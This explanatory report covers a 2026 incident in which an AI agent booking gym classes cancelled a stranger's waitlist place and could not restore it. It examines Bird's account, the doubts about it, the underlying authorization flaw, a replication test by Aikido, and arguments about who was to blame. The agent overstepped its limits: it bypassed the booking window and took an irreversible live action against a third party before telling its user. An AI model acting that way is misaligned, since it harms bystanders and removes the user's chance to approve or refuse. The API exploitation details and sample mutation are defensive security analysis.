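# The AI agent that cancelled a stranger's gym waitlist place (reported August 2026)

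## What the agent did, step by step

In about April 2026, Andrew Bird, the head of AI at the Australian software company Affinda, was using an AI agent to book gym classes. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Bird asked whether it could move him up the waitlist for a class. The agent found that the gym's booking software would let it cancel other people's reservations, and it tried this on a stranger at the front of the queue. The cancellation worked, and the agent could not reverse it.

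The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) broke the story on 10 August 2026, under a headline about the "first known Australian autonomous cyber attack". The harm was small. One person lost a place on the waitlist for a class, not in the class itself. Nearly everything known about the event comes from Bird, through either the ABC's report, which other outlets quoted at length, or an earlier post on Affinda's website, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. Some readers doubt the account for that reason.

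The date is approximate. The BBC article *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) puts the event in April. *Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives 30 April, which looks more like a placeholder for the month than a known day.

### The people and the software

Bird lives in Melbourne. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, the ABC used only his first name and said he worked for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026), a Fox News article republished by the American radio station KOTA, includes his job title. Neither the gym nor the separate company that supplies its booking software has been named, though Bird's post calls the software company a major provider. The member who lost the waitlist place has not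 spoken publicly, and Gupta knew of no formal complaint when writing *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (2026).

The AI model was Claude Opus 4.6, made by the American company Anthropic. An AI model is a trained system that takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a web page or cancel a booking by itself. For that it needs agent software, which gives the model its tools, memory and permissions and runs its actions. Bird used OpenClaw, an open-source program that the developer Peter Steinberger created. Steinberger told Information Age that any harness, as programmers also call agent software, could have produced the same result.

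OpenClaw was only a few months old at the time. The programmer Simon Willison, who traced its history for a talk, found that the project began in November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and went through several more names before becoming OpenClaw on 30 January 2026 (Willison, 2026). It runs on the user's own device, and the user directs it through an ordinary messaging app, in Bird's case WhatsApp. When Willison asked his own copy to list its tools, the list included reading and writing files, searching the web, controlling a browser and running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. A program that can run shell commands can write its own requests and send them to almost any online service.

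Online services receive such requests through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that programs can use to operate a service. When a gym member taps "cancel" in a booking app, the app sends the provider's server a request to cancel a particular reservation. The server receives only the request, so an agent that writes its own requests doesn't need the app. It can also request things the app never offers, such as a class in a week that the app's calendar does not yet show, or the cancellation of somebody else's reservation. Whether the request succeeds then depends on the server's checks.

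According to Bird's post, the provider's interface is a GraphQL API. GraphQL is a common format for such requests, and it separates "queries", which read information, from "mutations", which change it. Reading a timetable takes a query, while booking a class, joining a waitlist or cancelling a reservation takes a mutation.

### The loop behind an agent

The agent software sends the model the user's message and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text. If that text contains a tool request, such as fetching a page or running a command, the software carries out the action and sends the result back to the model as more text. The model then generates its next request, and this loop repeats until it generates an ordinary reply to the user.

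For a gym booking, the loop might start with the model requesting the timetable. The software fetches it, but next month's classes aren't open yet. The model then proposes sending a booking request for one of them directly to the API. If the server refuses, the refusal goes back to the model as another result, and the model can propose something else. If the server accepts, the agent has evidence that only the app enforces the booking window. Nobody has to plan the second attempt or tell the agent to look for a flaw. KOTA points out that a person who sees a full class might stop there, while an agent may keep looking for another route.

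A conventional chatbot has much less room to do this. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) distinguishes agents by their connected tools. An agent can use a browser, email and online services, and can carry out a series of actions without step-by-step instructions. Because it works in a loop, it may take many actions between one chat message and the next. Unless the setup requires human approval, meaning that the agent must ask a person before it takes certain actions, the user reads about those actions afterwards, as Bird did with the cancellation.

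### A chore, and a way around the booking window

Bird had started experimenting with OpenClaw earlier in the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. Tidy reports that he had already used it to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants. Popular classes at his gym filled quickly, and he wrote in his post that he was tired of refreshing the booking page in the hope of a place. He told the ABC that he was sitting on the couch when he thought, "Gee, this is a chore".

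Minutes later the agent reported that it had found a way to book him into classes several weeks ahead, far beyond the permitted window. This is the ABC's wording, as reproduced on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog (*AI Genie in the Wild*, 2026). Other accounts, including Bird's own post, give the period as months. The accounts also differ on whether the agent made any such bookings. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) reports that it booked the class months in advance, while Tom's Hardware reports that it offered Bird the option.

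In either version, the agent had bypassed a rule that other members had to follow. Early booking lets one member take a place before others can compete for it, though it doesn't remove anyone from a list. Bird already knew that his agent had found a way around the gym's limits when he asked it about the waitlist.

### One cancelled place

Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent acted before it replied. In its reply, which several outlets quote from the ABC, it said the API had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". An authorization check confirms that the person making a request is allowed to do what it asks, which is separate from authentication, or checking who that person is. The agent said it had tested this by cancelling the reservation of "the person in waitlist position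 #1", and that the cancellation "actually went through". It told Bird, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already."

Bird was fourth on the waitlist and would move up one place for each person removed from ahead of him. Reaching first place this way, as his question would have required, meant removing all three. The agent removed one, which left him third and without a place in the class.

Removing A moved Bird from fourth to third on the waitlist, so he needed three dropouts to get into the class instead of four. Removing B or C would have helped him just as much. But A lost more than B or C would have, because A was first in line and needed only one dropout to get in.

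The agent called the cancellation a test. In software, a careful test of a dangerous operation uses a dummy account or a dry run, which goes through the steps without making the final change. The agent used a real person's entry on a working system, so the test could succeed only by cancelling that person's place. In principle, the agent could have tested the same flaw more safely by trying to cancel a reservation on a second account set up by Bird, with his permission and the gym's.

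The agent's message describes removing one person from a waitlist, but several retellings describe greater damage. Tom's Hardware says the agent removed a participant from the class, and PhoneArena, a phone-news site, says it cancelled other people's reservations.

### The failed reversal and the apology

Bird asked the agent to undo the cancellation. "Bad news — I can't add them back," it replied. The attempt to restore the place had returned an error, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. The agent explained that the request to cancel a reservation lacked an authorization check, but the requests to create one and to join a waitlist each had one, according to PhoneArena's account of the published chat.

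The agent then apologized, writing, "Sorry about that." It admitted that it had run the test carelessly and said "a dry-run approach" would have been better than a live call, meaning a request that takes real effect. It also promised to remove nobody else from the waitlist, PhoneArena reports. The Next Web observes that the agent apologized for its method rather than for the cancellation itself, and the quoted words support this. The agent treated the cancellation as a badly run test and did not address whether it should have been looking for ways to cancel strangers' reservations at all. The model produced the apology after Bird objected, so it is weak evidence of how the model arrived at the action.

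Bird then told the agent to draft a responsible disclosure email, a private warning that lets a software maker fix a weakness before others learn of it. He says the draft explained the vulnerability, suggested fixes, and compared the faulty mutations with the ones that enforced authorization correctly. Bird acknowledges in his post that the agent did not do this unprompted: "I had to tell it to write that email".

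KOTA reports that the draft email went back to Bird for approval, and Information Age reports that he used the agent to send it to the software provider. So the email, unlike the cancellation, was reviewed by a person first.

### What Bird asked for and what the agent chose

Bird made four requests. He asked the agent to book a class, asked about moving up the waitlist, asked it to undo the cancellation, and asked for the email. In these requests, he didn't mention another member's reservation until after the agent had cancelled one.

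The second request matters most, but its exact wording is uncertain because the outlets paraphrase it. In the ABC passage that Schneier quotes, Bird asked "if it was possible" to move him to the top. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, reports that he asked whether the AI could move him up, and Tom's Hardware reports that he asked it to see if there was a way. Taken literally, all three are questions, and it would have been enough for the agent to answer truthfully that it saw no legitimate way to do it, or that the only way it had found was to cancel other people's places. In everyday speech, though, "can you move me up?" is often a polite instruction, and a human assistant would usually hear it as one. Bird plainly wanted to be higher on the list, and a fair reading is that he asked for that result, or at least invited it, but did not say how to achieve it.

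The agent chose its own methods. Bird had asked about his own position, but the agent looked for a weakness in how the server handled cancellations. When it found one, it sent a live request, although it could have described the flaw and stopped. It picked the person with the most to lose, and it acted before it replied, so Bird had no chance to refuse. Even if his question is read as an instruction to move him up, nothing in it called for sending a live request, picking that person or acting before replying.

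Engadget doubted Bird could have done much differently, since he had only asked for help with a gym booking. It wondered whether users must now tell an agent not to hack anything or push anybody off a waitlist. That complaint is fair for Bird's first request but less fair for his second, because by then the agent had already reported one way around the gym's rules, and he was asking it for an advantage over the people ahead of him.

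Bird told the ABC that the episode was "not the end of the world" and that he did not beat himself up about it, but that it was "a warning signal to use it responsibly". Tidy reports that Bird had not intended to cancel anybody's place. Bird sounded more uneasy in his earlier post, written the week Anthropic announced Mythos, a stronger model it was withholding from general release because it could find and exploit security flaws. He reasoned that if a weaker model could stumble on a real flaw while booking gym classes, the warnings about Mythos deserved to be taken seriously. "The bot was not malicious," he wrote. "It was helpful." He thought the generous permissions that made the agent useful had also let it go too far, but he still considered them worth granting.

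## How the story became public, and the doubts about it

Bird's post on Affinda's website and his account to the ABC appeared about four months apart. The surviving copy of the post is undated, but Bird wrote that the Mythos announcement had struck him "this week". Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so he was probably writing within a few days of that. By then his agent had already found the flaws and drafted the disclosure email, so the AI Incident Database's date of 30 April is about three weeks too late. The event could even have happened in March, since Bird wrote only that he had "recently" built the bot.

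Some later articles date the event too close to their own publication. PBS puts it in August. Sharma puts it a week before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, which would mean mid-year. A copy of the post stored on 25 May rules out both dates.

The ABC's reporter was Cam Wilson, according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026). Wilson is the broadcaster's first national AI reporter, an appointment announced in Influencing's *ABC hires Wilson as First National AI reporter*. Sharma had written up the story by mid-afternoon in Melbourne, and Engadget and Tom's Hardware followed on the same date. A day later, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discussed the case alongside AI companies' own disclosures of agents that had broken into other firms' systems.

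Few of these outlets did new reporting. The BBC approached Bird and noticed that his post was gone. Information Age interviewed Steinberger and two outside specialists. Fox News asked Anthropic for comment and received no reply. The number of articles is therefore weak evidence that the story is true, because most of them rest on the same interview and chat messages.

### The "first known" label

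The ABC's article, as reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*, opens more modestly than the headline about an "autonomous cyber attack". It calls the "accidental hack" the first known Australian case of "an emerging risk" from AI that can behave in unexpected ways. The ABC made both claims itself. Neither Slashdot's extract nor the longer retelling in NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* credits the "first known" label to a researcher, an agency or a register of incidents. The label appears to rest only on the ABC knowing of no earlier case.

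Other outlets repeated the label with varying certainty. Axios and The Next Web stated it as fact, while Information Age added "reportedly". AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian cyber security response team, calls the incident "what is believed to be" the first known case. Sumsub's *AI Assistant Exploits Gym Booking System in Australia* (2026) attributes the claim to unnamed "researchers". Sumsub, which sells identity checks, also incorrectly wrote that the agent had moved Andrew into the class.

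"First known" is a weak claim. Bird's case went almost unnoticed for four months, although he had described it on a public website under his own name, and other users whose agents did something similar may have told nobody. "Cyber attack" overstates the cancellation of one waitlist place. TechSpot described the case more narrowly and accurately as Australia's "first reported example" of an agent independently exploiting a live system during a routine task.

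### The official notice and the incident catalogues

A day after the ABC report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, published a notice about the case. The notice opens by attributing the story to ABC News, and the agency did not claim to have investigated, so the notice is not independent confirmation. The agency used the case to illustrate advice it had already given on AI agents, and it left out the "first known" label.

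The AI Incident Database entry lists two reports, Bird's post and the ABC article, and both lead back to Bird. The entry's editor hedged the wording to reflect this, using "reportedly" in the description and "alleged" before the names of the parties.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI incidents. Its entry on this case is titled *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*. An AI system wrote both the entry's summary and the reasoning for classing the case as an incident, and the entry carries a disclaimer that it should not be taken as the OECD's official view. Such listings help readers find the case, but they add no evidence that it happened.

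### Reasons for doubt

Bird had a commercial reason to tell this story. Affinda sells AI products, and his post appeared on the company's website below an invitation to try its platform. In the post he referred readers to *Desktop agents, not copilots, are the enterprise battleground for agentic AI*, where he had recently argued that businesses should care most about agents able to act on a user's computer. He had called such agents "a step change" in what non-technical staff could build. An anecdote about an agent that was almost too capable suits that argument. Information Age found that, in the most upvoted comment in a Reddit discussion, a user took his claims "with a huge grain of salt" because he sells AI to businesses.

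Bird later deleted the post without explaining why, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republication of Tidy's BBC article. He told the BBC, "I am unavailable to participate in an interview."

Nobody else has supplied the missing information. Outsiders cannot test the booking system or ask other members because the gym and the provider are still unnamed. According to Men's Fitness, the provider told the ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters. Engadget had reported that the provider did not respond, so the ABC may have added the reply after first publishing.

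A reader of Schneier's blog raised a more technical objection, arguing that if the agent could pick out the person at the front of the queue, the gym must have exposed its whole waitlist to the internet. The objection has some merit. To cancel a stranger's reservation, the agent needed an identifier for it, and the messages that the outlets quote do not explain how it got one. The server may have been sending the app more information about the queue than the app displayed. That would be a second weakness, and it is plausible, but Bird has not described it. The commenter also assumed that the agent had to pose as other members. According to Bird, it did not, because the server accepted the cancellation without checking whose reservation it was.

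Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a text is AI-generated, reportedly classified Bird's post as written by an AI model. Such results carry more weight than they used to. Indicator, a publication about online deception, notes that an influential 2023 paper found the detectors of the time unreliable, but a more recent one found that Pangram and other commercial tools perform far better. Still, an AI-written post can describe a real event. University of Maryland researchers ran Pangram on 186,000 American newspaper articles and found AI text in more than 9 percent of them, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and nobody concludes that the events in those articles were invented. It would also be unsurprising for the head of AI at an AI company to draft a blog post with AI. The result does give some reason not to rely on the post's exact wording, since a model can add or sharpen details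 and the author may leave them in.

Engadget suspected that some stories about rogue agents were marketing stunts, because they suggest to investors that the technology works. But it was writing about the giant AI companies, and there is no sign that Anthropic had any part in Bird's story.

Bird could also be honest but mistaken. The outlets' evidence that a stranger lost a place is the agent's message, and AI models sometimes report success when an action has failed. The person in first place might have dropped out at about the same moment, which would also have moved Bird from fourth to third. That would be quite a coincidence, and the agent's failed attempt to restore the place makes it less likely, but that failure is also known only from the agent's messages to Bird.

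### Evidence in its favour

The stored copy of Bird's post is eleven weeks older than the ABC report, so he did not invent the episode to join August's run of stories about agents breaking into systems. The commercial motive remains, since the post was already promoting his views in April. But the ABC report, which reached a much larger audience, identified him only as "Andrew" and did not name his employer. If he had been seeking publicity for Affinda, he would have wanted the company named.

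Besides Bird's account, the ABC had images of his chat with the agent, which it published. Information Age reproduced one of them. The messages include awkward practical details, such as the agent's explanation, quoted by Cyber Daily, that the removed person would have to rejoin the waitlist, "which would put them at the back". Chat images are easy to fake, and even genuine ones would show only what the agent wrote, not what the server did. Still, a hoaxer would have had to produce a technically coherent conversation and show it to a specialist reporter.

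The ABC also knew which company to ask, so the provider could have checked its own records and contradicted Bird. It refused to discuss security, a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies Bird's account.

The April post and the August chat agree on a fairly specific technical point, that the server checked authorization for some requests and not for others. Uneven checks of this kind are not unusual. Several programmers in the Slashdot discussion recognised the pattern and blamed the developers for relying on the app to enforce the rules. Much of the argument there was about whether "hack" was the right word.

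The story is also unflattering to Bird. His agent wronged a stranger, failed to repair the damage and did not get Bird into the class. People do invent unflattering stories about themselves, so this is only weak evidence that the story is true.

### Where the two accounts differ

| | Bird's post, April | ABC report, 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Full name and employer | "Andrew", at an unnamed AI company |
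| Agent software | Not named | OpenClaw |
| AI model | Opus 4.6 | Claude |
| Early booking | "Months" outside the window | "Months" in the opening, "several weeks" further down |
| Other people's reservations | The agent "could" cancel them | The agent cancelled one and could not restore it |

Most of these differences are harmless. A post about AI models has little need to name the agent software. The conflict between weeks and months troubled the same commenter on Schneier's blog, but NDTV's retelling shows that both figures come from the ABC's article. The conflict looks like loose editing rather than a change in Bird's story, and eight or ten weeks would fit either description.

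The last row is more serious because the most important part of the August story is missing from Bird's April account. In April, he wrote that the agent had discovered it could cancel other members' reservations and "bump them off the waitlist", but not that it had done so. He also did not mention his own place in the queue or the failed attempt to undo the cancellation.

Bird had good reason to leave the cancellation out of his April account. Announcing on an employer's website that an agent found a flaw is much safer than admitting that it used the flaw against a member of the public. The omission would also fit if the story was exaggerated between April and August. The chat images support the innocent explanation because they contain the agent's report of the live test, but no outlet has described any check of when the messages were sent. The evidence for the flaw is therefore better than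 the evidence for the cancellation, since Bird described the flaw in both April and August but mentioned the cancellation only in August.

### What would settle the matter

Most of the missing evidence, if it still exists, is on Bird's computer and the provider's servers. Servers commonly log each request with its time and the account that sent it. If Bird's description is accurate, the provider's logs for one day in March or April should show one member's waitlist place being cancelled from another member's account, followed soon afterwards by a failed attempt to restore it. If the member had simply dropped out, the cancellation would have come from their own account. Companies often delete old logs, so these may be gone.

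The provider could also confirm that it received Bird's email and fixed the flaw, without publishing any logs or naming the gym. A company has good reason to stay silent while a flaw is open, but less reason once the flaw is fixed. Bird could release the email himself, with its date and the provider's name removed.

He could also publish the full transcript, which would show the exact wording of his question about the waitlist, the requests the agent sent and the server's replies. Because he could have edited it, it would be most convincing alongside the provider's logs. The displaced member might also have evidence, if the booking system sent a cancellation notice.

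## The view that the booking software was at fault

The simplest explanation of the gym incident has little to do with AI. The booking system let one member cancel another's reservation, which no booking system should allow, and someone was going to discover the flaw eventually. Nothing in Bird's account suggests that the agent stole a password or broke encryption. It sent a request to cancel a reservation, and the server carried it out. A member who knew some web programming could have sent the same request by hand, since every major browser has tools for inspecting what a page sends to its server.

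TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes such weaknesses as conventional security problems, whoever or whatever sends the request. Niusha Shafiabady, who heads the IT discipline at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the flaw already existed and AI had only found it sooner than a person would have. She also faulted the agent, but saw the "real risk" in "fragile infrastructure".

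There is also a practical argument for looking at the software first. A check on the server would protect every member from any agent, and from any person who wanted their place, whereas a better-behaved agent would have spared only one person on one waitlist. The provider's programmers evidently knew how to write such a check, because Bird's April post mentions other operations that had one, so its absence here is more likely to be an oversight than a deliberate choice.

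Even so, the provider has received little of the attention. The AI Incident Database lists gym booking software among the systems implicated, but it names only Anthropic and Steinberger as developers. The provider's identity is not public, so the database probably could not have named it.

### A login is not a permission

Booking software should check who a user is at login (authentication) and whether that user is allowed to make each request (authorization). According to the agent's messages, the server did the first but skipped the second for cancellations.

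Take an invented example. Dana and Omar belong to the same gym. Omar is first on the waitlist for a Thursday class, and his entry has the reservation number 7302. Dana logs in to her own account and sends the server this GraphQL mutation, the type of request that changes data:

```
mutation {
  cancelReservation(id: 7302) {
    status
  }
}
```

The second line gives the operation and the reservation to cancel, and `status` makes the server report the result. The request also includes Dana's login token, a string of characters that the server issued when she signed in. The token is genuine and correctly identifies Dana, but the reservation number belongs to somebody else.

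A server with the flaw would handle the request like this:

```
function cancelReservation(request, id):
    member = memberFromLogin(request)
    if member is none: refuse
    reservation = findReservation(id)
    delete(reservation)
```

Dana has a valid login, so the server deletes Omar's place. The repaired version has one more line:

```
function cancelReservation(request, id):
    member = memberFromLogin(request)
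    if member is none: refuse
    reservation = findReservation(id)
    if reservation.owner is not member: refuse
    delete(reservation)
```

Now Dana can cancel her own reservations but not Omar's. Real code would also need an exception for the gym's staff, who sometimes have to cancel for members. If the real function was written for the front desk and later opened to members, that could explain why it lacked the ownership line, but nobody outside the provider knows how the gap arose.

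Security specialists call this mistake broken object-level authorization, or BOLA. It means that the server fails to check whether a user may act on a particular record (the "object"), such as a reservation. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) uses an older name for much the same thing, insecure direct object reference. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, put BOLA first in the 2023 edition of its list of the ten main API security risks. TechRepublic was still citing that edition in late August 2026.

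Replacing 7302 with a long random string would make Omar's reservation harder to guess. It wouldn't help once the string leaked, for instance in a server reply that listed the whole queue.

The ownership line also fails if the server takes the member's identity from the wrong place. In May, the security company Aikido (2026) reported this flaw in Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents. Parts of Agno accepted whatever user identifier the caller supplied, so anyone with a valid login could enter another user's identifier and reach that user's data. The fix takes the identity from the login token instead.

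GraphQL standardises the format of requests but doesn't itself check whether a member is allowed to make them. The service's programmers write the function that carries out each mutation, and they must put that check either in every function or in code that all the functions share. If they add it one function at a time, they can forget one. The omission is hard to notice because the app shows members a cancel button only for their own reservations, so everything appears to work.

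Many GraphQL servers also send a list of the queries and mutations they accept when asked. An agent with this list could find operations that the app never displays. It is unknown whether the gym's server offered one.

### Why the cancellation worked and the repair failed

The agent's explanation of the failed reversal, as PhoneArena summarises it, amounts to the following:

| Operation | Reported authorization check | What this meant for the agent |
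|---|---|---|
| Create a reservation | Yes | It could book for Bird, but not for another member |
| Join the waitlist | Yes | It could add Bird, but not another member |
| Cancel a reservation | No | It could cancel the stranger's place |

The cancellation went through because the server did not check that the reservation belonged to the account sending the request. The agent could not then put the stranger back on the waitlist from Bird's account, because the server did make that check when adding someone. *This is going to hurt. Part 4*, a blog post by the Dutch software company Conduction, calls this a "classic one-way bug".

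Removing the check on joining wouldn't have solved the problem either. People who join a waitlist normally go to the end of it. Bird had already moved from fourth place to third, so the stranger would have returned in fourth place at best.

A proper undo would return the deleted entry to its old position. Software can offer this if it marks entries as cancelled instead of erasing them, but it may offer it only to staff. The gym's front desk might have been able to restore the place even though the agent could not. The retellings don't mention anybody asking the gym to do this, although the class was still some days away.

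The table is based on the agent's own diagnosis, which Bird's April post partly supports. The failed restoration is also consistent with that diagnosis, but the error could have had another cause, such as a badly formed request.

### A limit that was probably only in the app

The early bookings involve a different mistake. The server apparently didn't check the date. An ownership check would have let those requests through, because Bird was entitled to book classes for himself.

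The most likely explanation is that the limit existed only in the interface members see. A web page can grey out dates beyond next week while the server behind it accepts any date it receives. it-daily's *Autonomous Hack Targets Gym Booking* concludes that the restriction "apparently" existed only at the website level. One Slashdot reader imagined a programmer deciding to limit the date picker and keep the API as flexible as possible. Both inferred the cause from what the agent achieved.

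Aikido made the same assumption when it built an imitation of the gym's website to test the agent. According to The Hacker News, the imitation had a seven-day booking limit that only the web page enforced, and a cancel function that didn't check ownership. Claude Opus 4.6, running on OpenClaw, got past the limit in nine of ten runs. So an agent can easily get around a limit like this, at least when the user points it towards the API, as all of Aikido's opening messages did. The test can't confirm how the real system worked, because Aikido designed the imitation itself.

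The inference also depends on whether the agent made any early bookings, and the accounts differ on this. If it did, the server must have accepted dates outside the window. If it only offered to, it may just have seen later classes in the server's reply, and the server might have refused to book them.

If the inference is right, the fix is to make the server refuse any booking dated beyond the window, which is as short a change as the one for cancellations. A programmer on Slashdot recommended enforcing the limit in both the app and the server, because the app's check saves the server from handling pointless requests, but said that "the back-end is where the real safety is".

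### How common the mistake is

The individual cases that security companies publish show that programmers were still making the mistake in 2026, including in software that does much the same job as the gym's. Neither those cases nor OWASP's ranking, which is a judgement about risk, shows what share of booking systems have the flaw.

One example is Salon Booking System, which lets customers book appointments online. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-40768* describes an insecure direct object reference in versions up to 10.30.24. That flaw was worse than the gym's in one respect, because an attacker needed no login. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50323 · Dimitri Grassi · Salon Booking System* (2026), published on 17 June, rates its severity at 7.3 out of 10.

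OpenReception, an appointment platform with end-to-end encryption, had a subtler gap. Its server gives each new client a temporary token for making a first booking. Rapid7 reports that the server tied this token to the client's encryption key and a scrambled form of their email address, among other things, but not to the "channel" the client was booking. The server could therefore use the token to confirm who held it, but not which channel they were allowed to book.

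Paperclip, a program in which AI agents work on shared tasks, also had uneven checks like the gym's. According to Aikido, before a fix this spring the server applied its ownership rules inconsistently, and one agent could sometimes change another's tasks or stop a workspace they shared.

It is less clear whether AI-written software is making the problem worse. A commenter on Schneier's blog predicted that it would, just as agents begin to hunt for such flaws. He described a family friend with no programming background who was building a website to manage his holiday home rental. The prediction is plausible, because an amateur who tests a new site from a single account will see every button work, and a missing ownership check produces no error until a second user tries something improper. But the commenter gave no figures, so the prediction remains untested. It also fits the gym case poorly,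 since Bird described the company behind the booking system as "a major software provider", and nobody has claimed that AI wrote its code.

AI can also help find these gaps. Before releasing its software, a provider could ask an agent to compare the mutations, as Bird's agent did for the disclosure email.

### An email to support, and no word of a fix

Bird wrote that the agent drafted its email "to support". If that means the provider's customer support address, a technical warning about mutations may not reach a programmer quickly, or at all, because support staff mostly deal with billing and lost passwords. Tidy reports instead that Bird asked the agent to alert the gym's owners. The owners could not have repaired the software, but they were better able to help the person who had lost a waitlist place.

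No reply to the email has become public, and the provider's only known statement is its refusal to discuss security with the ABC. On the day the story broke, Conduction noted that the reporting did not cover whether anybody had fixed the flaw. The longer articles that KOTA and TechRepublic published later in August did not report a fix either.

If the flaw was in software that the provider supplies to many gyms, as Bird's description suggests, members of other gyms could have lost places in the same way. The provider may have fixed the flaw within days of the email and seen no reason to announce the fix, or it may have overlooked the email.

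Companies sometimes mishandle such warnings. SiliconANGLE (2025) says that the security firm Pen Test Partners reported flaws in the train operator Eurostar's chatbot through Eurostar's official channel in mid-June 2025. The firm got no reply and followed up several times by email, then on LinkedIn. It says a Eurostar security executive eventually replied and suggested that its persistence could look like blackmail. If professional researchers can have this much trouble with an official channel, silence after one email from a gym member is weak evidence about whether the provider read it or acted on it.

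### Advice for operators of online services

OWASP's remedy, as TechRepublic summarises it, is to check authorization wherever a server receives a record's identifier and acts on that record. The server should make this check for reading, changing and deleting. Reading is easy to neglect because it changes nothing, but a server that reveals other people's reservation numbers gives a person part of what they need to cancel those reservations.

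A provider can test for the gym's flaw with two dummy accounts. It makes a reservation with one, then logs in as the other and tries to cancel that reservation by sending a request directly to the API. The test is worth repeating for every operation that takes an identifier. Testing through the app won't reveal the flaw, because the app has no button for cancelling somebody else's place.

The notice from ASD warns operators that AI agents may find and exploit weaknesses "at speed and scale". It recommends that software developers scan their products for vulnerabilities, possibly using AI, and follow security practices suited to their size. It also recommends "appropriate authentication processes", but these would not have prevented this cancellation. By the agent's account, the software lacked an authorization check, and a stronger login would only have confirmed that the request came from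 Bird's account.

Most gyms buy their booking software and cannot inspect it. Gupta suggests that small businesses ask their providers what authorization checks separate one customer's account from another's. A more specific question is whether and when the provider tested each operation with two accounts.

Some precautions limit the damage when a check is missing. If the software keeps cancelled entries with their old positions, staff can restore a place within minutes. If it also notifies people when their place is cancelled, they can complain while there is still time to restore it.

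### The unlocked door

Critics of this view usually reply that being able to do something on a poorly secured system does not make it permissible. A Slashdot reader granted that the gym's security could have been better, but compared the case to walking into a house past signs telling people to keep out. Another did not want to live in a world where anything a system allows is acceptable. A third said that if a human assistant had done the same things, nobody would be arguing about who had acted in bad faith. Whether poor protection makes a difference in criminal law is a separate question.

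Defenders of the agent can answer that a program can learn what an API's owner permits only by sending a request and seeing whether the server accepts or refuses it. One participant in the Slashdot argument made roughly this case, reasoning that the agent had simply sent what the server appeared to require.

The defence has some force for the early bookings, since an agent might reasonably assume that a server allows a date it accepts, though this agent had itself reported that those dates were beyond the permitted window. The defence fails for the cancellation because the agent had the information it needed to stop, having mentioned both "other people's reservations" and the missing check in its message to Bird.

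Aikido's test is another reason not to blame the software alone. The imitation gym lacked the same check in all ten runs, but The Hacker News reports that the agent cancelled another member's booking in only two of them. Ten runs are too few to give a reliable rate, and the imaginary users' requests varied, but a missing check evidently doesn't determine what an agent will do.

Those numbers also support the case against the provider. If even a small fraction of agents will use such a hole, a service with thousands of members can expect one to do so, and only the provider can close the hole for everyone. Conduction suggests that a human attacker might never have found the gym's flaw. That seems right, if only because few people would spend an evening studying a server's requests to gain one place on a waitlist. With an agent, the search takes the user almost no effort. Bill Simpson-Young,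 who runs the Australian AI safety research organisation Gradient Institute, made a broader version of this point to the ABC. In remarks that Gupta quotes, he said the online world runs on "software that has holes", and that this arrangement breaks down once capable agents can operate at scale and speed.

This view is therefore much more convincing as advice about prevention than as a judgment about who was to blame. A provider that leaves out an ownership check has failed its customers, even if nobody exploits the gap. But it was the agent that selected the person at the front of the queue and sent the request. Andrew Kay of Illumio, a company that sells tools for containing security breaches, divided the responsibility three ways when he spoke to Information Age. He called the user's goal the "trigger", the AI's autonomy the "accelerant" and the broken authorization the "vulnerability",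 and he thought there should have been safeguards against all three.

The comparison with a burglar is imperfect because a burglar chooses to walk through the unlocked door, whereas Bird asked for a better place in the queue and learned of the cancellation afterwards. He had, however, given the agent the means to act without asking him first.

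## The view that the instructions and permissions were at fault

Two criticisms concern Bird's side rather than the gym's. One is that he asked for an advantage over other members and set no limits on how the agent should get it. The other is that the agent software should have asked him before it cancelled anything. A user can try to fix the first problem by adding a sentence to the instructions, but the second requires a change of settings.

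### What the question left open

A reader of Schneier's blog wondered why Bird was alarmed, since he had asked the bot to move him up and it had done so. Another reader thought the gym should expel Bird if the story was true.

They have a point, because nobody can move up a waitlist unless somebody else moves down or leaves. If the gym had put Bird at the top, the three people ahead of him would each have dropped one position but stayed in the queue. The agent instead removed one of them, which was worse for that person than losing one place. ASD wrote that Bird had not explicitly approved the removal, and NDTV wrote that he had not asked for it. Both statements are accurate, but he had still asked for something that could only happen if other members lost out.

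Bird's question can be read as a request for information, a polite order, or an instruction to find out. If the only way to learn what a server allows is to try it, asking "is it possible?" amounts to asking for a trial, and the agent did describe the cancellation as a test. On that reading, Bird would have needed to say both that he only wanted an answer and that the agent should change nothing while looking for one.

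Shafiabady told Information Age that the case was a "textbook alignment failure", meaning that the AI did not do what its user intended. In her summary, Bird asked for a booking, and the agent took the goal literally, found a flaw and removed another user. This leaves out Bird's second request, so the removal seems less connected to what he asked for than it was. Her point about literalness is also only half right, because the agent may have taken the goal literally but did not take his question that way.

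Another commenter on Schneier's blog compared such requests to "make it so", the starship captain's order in *Star Trek*, which specifies a result and leaves the method to whoever receives it. The commenter thought experienced commanders knew not to give such orders. These orders often work between people, because a subordinate usually knows which methods the commander would never accept. Bird's question depended on the agent knowing this too.

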